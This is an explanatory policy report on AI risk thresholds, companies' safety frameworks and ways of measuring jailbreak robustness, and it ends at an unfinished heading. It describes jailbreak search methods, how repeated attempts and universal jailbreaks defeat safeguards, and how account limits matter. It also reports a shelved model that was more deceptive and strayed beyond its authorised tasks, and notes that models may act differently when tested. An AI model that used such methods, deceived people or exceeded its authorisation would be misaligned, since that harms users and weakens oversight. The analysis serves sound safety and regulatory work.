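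The estimated damage rose with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to AI tools hindering skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the imaginary experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so pulled the average down. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

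These models omit some things that matter especially when comparing risk with a threshold. They assume that defenders do not react, although real defenders would. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and may miss rare, enormous losses, so the true risk could be higher. The method also starts from the rate of existing attacks, so it works poorly for new kinds of attack, for which that rate is zero. Modellers can include an allowance for routes to harm they have not thought of, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

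The nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime. If a government set a limit for all cybercrime, a regulator would have to decide how much of that limit to allot to each scenario. That requires estimating how much of the total harm the scenarios represent.

The study also leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities because, in their view, determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards. They suggest that, as safeguards improve, the product should also include the chance that an attacker gets that access. Estimating that chance means measuring jailbreak robustness. If safeguards kept out nine attackers in ten, the harm that AI adds would fall by roughly 90%.

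### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and colleagues, uses a second method, Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which circles stand for uncertain facts and arrows show which facts affect others. Each circle has a table of probabilities that depend on the circles pointing to it. Given new evidence about one fact, a computer updates the probabilities of the rest.

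Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model gives attackers substantial help. A test flags 80% of models that do and 10% of models that do not. Out of 100 such models, the test would flag 16 of the 20 that give substantial help and 8 of the 80 that do not. After a positive result, the chance that the model gives substantial help is therefore 16 out of 24, or about 67%. If the regulator had started at 5%, the same result would have raised the estimate to about 30%.

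Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but theirs follows one chain of attack steps. Jackson's team wants to represent the wider set of conditions that determine whether a threat crosses a threshold, including the state of defences. Their network would output a probability that could trigger a response set in advance, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. This is closer to what a regulator needs, and it would let people see how much each piece of evidence contributed to the probability. The team is still only proposing that researchers explore the approach, which would first require building a network with many variables.

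The method has three limits, according to the workshop paper. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The tables also grow quickly, since a yes-or-no fact that depends on three others needs 8 probabilities and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Finally, experts must supply many of these probabilities with few past cases to guide them, so a network may organise their guesses without making them more accurate.

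Simplifying the network can also distort the estimate by leaving out dependencies between steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If everyone who completes the first step also completes the second, it succeeds 10% of the time. Such dependencies are likely with AI, since a model that is good at one part of an attack is often good at others. Murray and colleagues deal with this partly by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

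### How a small disagreement decides the verdict

Another invented example shows how this uncertainty affects a legal limit. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Suppose also that the law forbids any model that raises this chance by more than one percentage point.

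One panel of experts thinks a new model would triple the number of attempts and double the success rate. With 300 attempts and a 2 in 10,000 chance of success for each, the yearly risk rises to about 5.8%. A second panel thinks the model would raise attempts by 20% and the success rate by 10%, for a yearly risk of about 1.3%. The first panel would therefore ban the model for adding 4.8 percentage points of risk, while the second would allow it because it adds only 0.3.

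The model crosses the limit if it roughly doubles the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. In the malware workshop, experts' estimates fell on both sides of that limit. From a baseline of 25%, an estimate of 33% is an increase of about a third, while estimates of 55 to 60% are more than double. If everything else about the attack stayed the same, the first estimate would give a yearly risk of 1.3%, which is below the limit, and the others would give at least 2.2%, which is above it.

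It would take a long time to settle the dispute by counting successful attacks. The chance of a decade without one is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 55% if it is 5.8%. Such a decade would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, and the model in question would have been obsolete for most of it.

### Which obstacles are missing data

The 22 workshop participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. The workshop paper sorts obstacles by whether they come from missing data, unresolved concepts or institutions. This distinction matters to lawmakers because each kind of obstacle has a different remedy.

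Data on cyberattacks exist, but they often do not show what AI contributed. Common databases of software flaws, for instance, typically do not record whether AI helped to find or exploit one. Benchmark results can show that a capability exists, but not how often people would misuse it. Developers may also report results selectively, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Better reporting would help with some of these problems, but as criminals make AI part of their ordinary work, nobody will be able to observe what they would have achieved without it. The participants thought controlled studies with recruited volunteers might be the only substitute. Nobody can collect data on catastrophes that have not happened, and the thresholds are meant to prevent them from happening.

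Other problems would remain even with much better data. Researchers have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, how much detail to include, or how many scenarios are enough. The number of scenarios is a particular problem for thresholds, because a model that covers only a few produces something closer to a minimum than a full estimate. A regulator who wants assurance that a risk is below a limit needs a maximum. Using AI models as experts may also be circular, because they would be helping to estimate the danger from systems like themselves.

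The participants expected several risk models to coexist, as in climate science, and saw this as an advantage. If models with different assumptions produce similar results, we can be more confident in those results. The models may also rank safeguards in the same order even when their estimates of total damage differ. The ranking helps a company decide where to spend money, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the total is above or below a limit.

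One institutional obstacle is deciding who should do the risk modelling. Some participants wanted developers to produce the first risk model and independent evaluators to check it using their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it. A full attack scenario could help attackers, so participants suggested giving the details only to trusted bodies and publishing the broader findings. Some also wanted legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have fixed it. A legislature can act on most of these points without waiting for better science. The EU has already made risk modelling part of its code of practice, although the code does not define the "state of the art" methods it calls for.

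### False precision and hidden guesses

A critic could say that a figure such as $103 million a year makes a guess look like a measurement. Many of the workshop participants similarly worried that complicated models could give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. The danger is greater in law than in research, because a company near a limit could choose the scenarios, experts and percentile that give a low estimate.

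Murray and colleagues reply that people who decline to give a number are still guessing. A company that releases a model because its added risk is not "significant" has made an estimate, but nobody else can check it. If researchers predict that AI will increase the damage tenfold and it barely changes, they know that they have to revise their risk model. Numbers also help experts find out exactly where they disagree, as happened in the malware workshop. These are good reasons to require companies to make estimates and publish their assumptions.

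The case for banning a model because its estimated risk exceeds a limit is weaker, since two competent assessors could follow the same method and reach opposite verdicts without either making an error that a court could identify. A regulator could make their answers agree by specifying the scenarios, the number of attackers, the percentile to use and a table that converts test results into probabilities. Companies would then know what they had to achieve, and the public could challenge the regulator's assumptions. But the table would still rely partly on experts' guesses, and it would need revision as models improved. The participants thought that events such as the release of a much more capable model should prompt a review, in addition to any scheduled reviews.

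Safety regulators in other industries combine probabilistic and deterministic methods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines five mature safety-critical industries and concludes that AI needs a similar mixture. It recommends guarantees that do not depend on an estimated probability for events that society will not tolerate at all, and probabilistic assessment for other risks. Such guarantees are difficult to give for AI because developers train these systems instead of designing each part, so the paper calls for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

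## Thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves

Companies have used written AI thresholds for longer than any legislature has. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that links thresholds to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. Nine use capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for later changes to the framework.

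### How four companies word one threshold

The thresholds for biological weapons are the easiest to compare. In the table, Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and the other companies' wording comes from METR's comparison. Meta's baseline comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

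| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can... | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated here; for a higher threshold, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
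| Google DeepMind | help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

Two assessors could disagree about any of these thresholds, because none of the companies says how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's baseline is the most definite, since anyone can find out which tools existed in 2021. Meta's is the least definite because "uniquely enable", read literally, makes the result depend on what competitors have already released. If Meta and a competitor finish equally dangerous models, the first one released might cross the threshold while the second does not. Some of the scenarios behind Meta's threshold are more concrete. For example, a trial with volunteers could test the scenario in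 which small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

Measurement is hard for all four. OpenAI tracks only risks that are measurable and meet its other criteria, but measuring "meaningful" help to a novice requires the same difficult uplift studies as any other limit on assistance. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, so applying it also requires estimating risk. Two smaller developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores. These are easy to measure, but, as the malware workshop found, experts can disagree widely about what a score means for real attacks.

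Whether a company can realistically meet its threshold depends partly on its competitors, and the companies' frameworks account for this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Google said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework accounts for competitors without a separate clause, because its baseline already includes other companies' models. Anthropic promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but most of its promises to delay a model depend on them. Such clauses make a framework easier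 for a company to follow, but they also make the company's actions harder to predict.

Outsiders can do little to check compliance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's internal safety group approves the threat models behind its thresholds. Meta assesses its own models against its own scenarios. In March 2025, Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a later revision might reach the threshold itself. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

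After a model crosses the first threshold, the company has to decide whether its safeguards make it fit for release. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a second threshold, and the companies word it even more loosely than the first. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" harm. A drop test gave the helmet law's "sufficiently shock-absorbent" a measurable value, but these phrases have no equivalent test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's policy, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for its safeguards against misuse.

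The Forum is candid, for an industry body, about why thresholds are hard to set. It says that there is too little data for estimating risk, that companies have to plan for capabilities no model yet has, and that the same knowledge of biology can speed up drug discovery and make it easier to build a weapon. Like the experts surveyed in 2024, it does not think companies should decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

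### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

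Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could improve a great deal without waiting for new science.

That argument is strongest for governance, where a company that combined the best practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Most companies could appoint an executive responsible for risk, as Anthropic had done, but the median score on this criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis and evaluation, combining the best practices would yield only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development, which would make this area poorly suited to a detailed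 legal requirement.

Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control over AI systems, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Companies also left themselves discretion over the most serious steps, for example by writing that they "may consider" pausing development.

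The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. So a careful company with a short policy could score below a careless one with a long policy. The scoring involves judgement, and one of the researchers helped write the risk management scheme on which the criteria are based. Anthropic's score predates the company's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

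Even so, the vagueness the researchers documented matters for law, because legislators have started to rely on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that made a precise promise would take on more legal risk than one that promised to do something "as appropriate", which would have an easy defence.

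### May 2025: a line that Anthropic could not rule out crossing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not determined was far enough below one. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections, but it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did. It kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

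The protections included safety classifiers for a narrow range of requests about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's early tests suggested that these classifiers would substantially reduce successful jailbreaks. The protections also included more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. A model's files are so large that stealing them at a limited speed would give staff time to notice.

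Anthropic's threshold changed what the company did, even though nobody could say whether Opus 4 had crossed it and only Anthropic judged the matter. It worked because the policy put the burden of proof on the company, so doubt led to more protection. If legislators copied this rule, a regulator would have to decide only whether the company had shown that its model was clearly below the threshold, which is easier than proving that the model was above it. The rule is bearable when doubt leads only to safeguards that the company can afford. If doubt led to a ban, the rule could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely.

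By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

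OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out that a model had "critical cyber capabilities", the higher of the two levels in its framework. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at the lower level. OpenAI requires safeguards for models at the critical level during development as well as before release.

Turning on a safeguard does not guarantee that it keeps working. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders were even less likely to find it.

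### February 2026: Anthropic loosens its pledge to pause

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Many people understood this as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready. A less prominent clause let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

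Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept its existing protections but turned many of the stronger ones planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It may also delay models in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

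Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, which weakened its case that others should act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe.

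The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its own models, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold might have forced it to stop. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of the company's arguments for the change. A law that left companies to measure their own models would create the same incentive.

Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, were critical at first. They thought that without the pledge Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argued that if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They said it could also have made promises that were easy to keep whatever competitors did, such as requiring the board to approve the most capable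 models. The new public risk reports still left the company "grading its own homework", with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

They nevertheless took a more favourable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

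The threshold therefore did not bind Anthropic for long, because the company could rewrite the policy before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet. Two of its reasons for doing so support legislation. A law that applied to all developers in a country would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, although it would not cover competitors abroad. A government could also provide some of the security that a company cannot. But a law would not make the tests less ambiguous.

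### November 2026: the threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. It fears that very rapid progress could bring all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Until February 2026, the threshold had two levels, and a model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the lower level and left a single level that resembled the old higher one.

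In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the new threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. The difference is large, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results.

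In July Anthropic revised the definition again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The company wrote in its record of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

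Reviews of Anthropic's reports support this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a survey of model use that METR considered weak evidence, for reasons including its sample size and the framing of its questions. The public version of the next report, in August, put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

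METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

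METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended S-1 filing, a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

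The threshold is numerical, which makes it more precise than most, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether it had been met depended on the choice of benchmarks and companies. The company could rely on expected progress, which let it act before the evidence was conclusive. That is useful for an early warning but would be a weak basis for enforcement, since a regulator would have to prove what the company ought to have expected.

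METR had much better access than outsiders normally get, but the public cannot check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator could insist on seeing that evidence, but it would probably also have to keep much of it secret.

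Declaring the threshold met did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy requires it to pursue security projects, keep detailed records of its AI development and publish risk reports with outside review. It has to delay a model only in the two situations that depend on its competitors. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models later that month, and Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) linked the pause to improving the company's filters against misuse.

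### September 2026: OpenAI shelves a model

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after poor test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

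Here the company did reach a clear verdict, and it accepted a commercial cost. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas with capability thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Alignment is not one of them. The decision therefore shows that an internal standard can stop a release, but it provides little evidence about whether the published thresholds would.

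It also leaves legislators without a passing score to copy. A law could require every developer to test alignment before release and to withhold a model that fails. But unless the law also specified the tests and the passing score, a company under more commercial pressure could set an easier standard and lawfully release a similar model.

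## What jailbreak robustness is and how it is measured

Jailbreak robustness is how well an AI system's safeguards resist attempts to get its help in causing harm. It can be tested only if the type of attacker, their effort and the harms are specified, because a system may stop an amateur for an afternoon but fail against a paid specialist within a week, and it may be well protected against misuse in biology but not in hacking.

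### Attacker, effort and harm

Two recent tests assume different attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes someone who sends a single message, reads the answer and knows nothing about how the system works inside. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, assumes someone with software that combines 67 known techniques. Neither attacker changes tactics after a refusal, so a system could do well on both tests and still fail against a person who does.

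The effort put into an attack can change the result just as much. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Against one model, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in longer conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models, and some models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. A model's score on one kind of test is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the other.

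Testers also need to define which requests are harmful. According to *ClearHarm*, a set of test questions from FAR.AI, many questions in other benchmarks are only ambiguously harmful, and some developers' policies allow a model to answer them. Timm and colleagues had two experts review each of their most technical requests to try to avoid this problem. The experts still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial ones.

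A lawmaker must also decide whether one harmful answer matters. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that a universal jailbreak lets someone carry out a harmful process that requires many exchanges with the model. Timm and colleagues count a technique as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology. This test separates a reusable technique from a lucky answer, but it doesn't measure how serious a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026) describes a severity scale that is meant to do so in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

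### Problems that need other tests

Jailbreak robustness is different from robustness to prompt injection, though drafters may be tempted to put both into one clause. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page, and the user is usually the victim. A system can refuse every request for a weapon and still follow planted instructions to send out its user's files. The AI security company Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for prompt injection.

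A system is robust to ordinary errors if it keeps working despite typing mistakes, poor data or unusual cases. Nobody chooses these errors to defeat the system, so a representative sample of them can predict how it will perform later. A sample of past jailbreaks is much weaker evidence of future performance because attackers choose jailbreaks to get past the system's defenses.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing or run it without the developer's filters. A jailbreak test that only sends prompts does not measure resistance to retraining. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) partly accounts for public weights by testing open-weight models without filters and closed models through their developers' own services. A law that covers both kinds of model would need a separate requirement for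 retraining, or its prompt test would leave that risk unmeasured.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts. If testers send 1,000 attack prompts and 30 of the answers are unsafe, the rate is 3%. The test takes few resources to run, and testers can repeat it on many models.

The measured success rate of jailbreaks depends on what testers count as a success. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates in published studies, partly because some studies count any answer that is not a refusal, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful request. In their own benchmark, graders give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. An answer that praises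 an attack but contains no useful information can therefore count as unsafe, which may suit a consumer product but not a law aimed at weapons.

AI models do most of the grading, and they make mistakes. In a check against human labels, the MLCommons grader marked 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. If the second rate held throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe system would have 37.9% of its answers marked unsafe, about twice the average the benchmark reported under attack. The grader presumably does better on plain refusals than on the difficult answers in the check. Timm and colleagues' grader has the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging only 2.3% of harmless answers but missing 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If it always missed that share, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

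An average over many techniques also understates the danger, because attackers can choose the most effective one. In the MLCommons results, the two most effective categories of technique produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

### Expert hours and the cost of an attack

Testers can instead record how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, since it measures how much work an attack takes. But one team's search is a single observation. A second team might need a tenth of the time because it broke an earlier version of the system, has better software or is lucky.

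Timm and colleagues estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Their imaginary attacker tries a technique on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 more. The attacker repeats this until one technique proves universal. The cost depends on the price of each query, the share of techniques that work and how different those techniques are, since ten versions of one idea exploit a single weakness. The estimates for the four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold.

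The ranking is more reliable than the prices, which assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. Against the weakest model, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques were universal in at least one field, compared with 385 of 500 combinations that one experienced tester chose.

### Bounties and contests

A company can also offer money to anyone who breaks its safeguards. Bounties attract people with methods that the company's own testers might not think of. Gray Swan runs public contests of this kind. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan's new arena had $300,000 in prizes.

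Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once.

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a system has no weaknesses, although a successful claim proves that it has one. The prize may be too small, or the people with the best methods may prefer to use or sell them. Others may keep quiet for legal reasons. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes secrecy agreements that suppress publication, reporting channels that differ between companies, and researchers who fear that testing breaches a developer's terms of use. A legislature could improve the evidence from bounties by protecting researchers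 who report what they find.

### Harmless requests that safeguards block

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

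The overall rate of wrongful refusals can also mislead, because a filter for biological weapons may block almost nobody in general use but many of the biologists who ask about viruses. Artificial Analysis therefore tests harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It combines the two results in one score that gives more weight to refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Scale AI reports the two rates separately on its FORTRESS leaderboard. Separate limits would suit a law better, because a developer could not offset a bad result on one with a good result on the other.

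### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, has made the most systematic attempt to standardise these tests. Its main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to the same requests under attack

In an example from MLCommons, a model answers safely 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points. Comparing the two rates separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary behaviour.

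The first version, 0.5, came out in October 2025. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported an average gap of 19.81 points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. Under attack, 35 of the 39 text models received a lower grade and none did better than "Good", according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. MLCommons did not name the models, and it warned that the grader's error rates were too high for high-stakes decisions. Version 0.7, released in February 2026, is a classification of attacks for choosing what to include in later tests (MLCommons, 2026).

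The latest version, 1.0, followed in October 2026. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight open-weight models with and without jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was largest for some of the harms that models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass destruction and similar weapons. A model's score on plain requests is therefore a poor measure of its resistance to attack.

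MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and grader between the two tests, so the fall in the average gap from 19.81 to 7.57 points does not mean that models became safer. The three smaller models in the new test still had an average gap of about 21 points.

Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than normally. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests. The grader may also have misread some answers. The data do not show which explanation is right. If the models failed to understand the requests, a more capable successor might understand them and comply.

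The gap would make a poor pass mark by itself. A model whose safe answers fall from 99% to 89% under attack has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of 5 but gives about three times as many unsafe answers under attack. MLCommons bases its grades on the unsafe rate under attack, but sets most of them relative to a reference model. A system is "Good" if its unsafe rate under attack is between half and one and a half times the reference model's normal unsafe rate. If a law required a grade of "Good", the acceptable level of harm would depend on the reference model.

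Version 1.0 also left out the closed models that most concern many lawmakers, because MLCommons wanted to keep its prompts private and the developers' terms of service may prohibit such testing. The results therefore reveal little about how well the extra filters that closed models usually have work. Maple and colleagues plan to add closed systems in a later version, and a government could help by giving approved testers a right of access to them. For version 1.1, they promise a better grader, more human labels, a wider range of attacks and requests from a private set.

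### Repeated attempts

A low jailbreak success rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
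| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The middle row uses the rate for the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November contest. But real attempts are not independent. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, and at the contest's overall success rate of 2.8%, almost anyone who tried that often would have succeeded at least once. About three quarters of participants never did. Many probably gave up early, but skill must also matter, so the average rate may not apply to either novices or experts.

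A developer can make a successful jailbreak less likely by limiting the number of tries. If it closes an account after ten attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has about a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance rises to 63%. Checks on who may open an account are therefore part of a system's robustness, although a test of the model alone would not measure them. These checks offer no protection once an attacker has downloaded the model.

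A universal jailbreak greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a plan requires 20 answers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, getting them all takes about 2,000 attempts on average, which gives the developer many opportunities to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, it takes about 27.

### What no success in N tries proves

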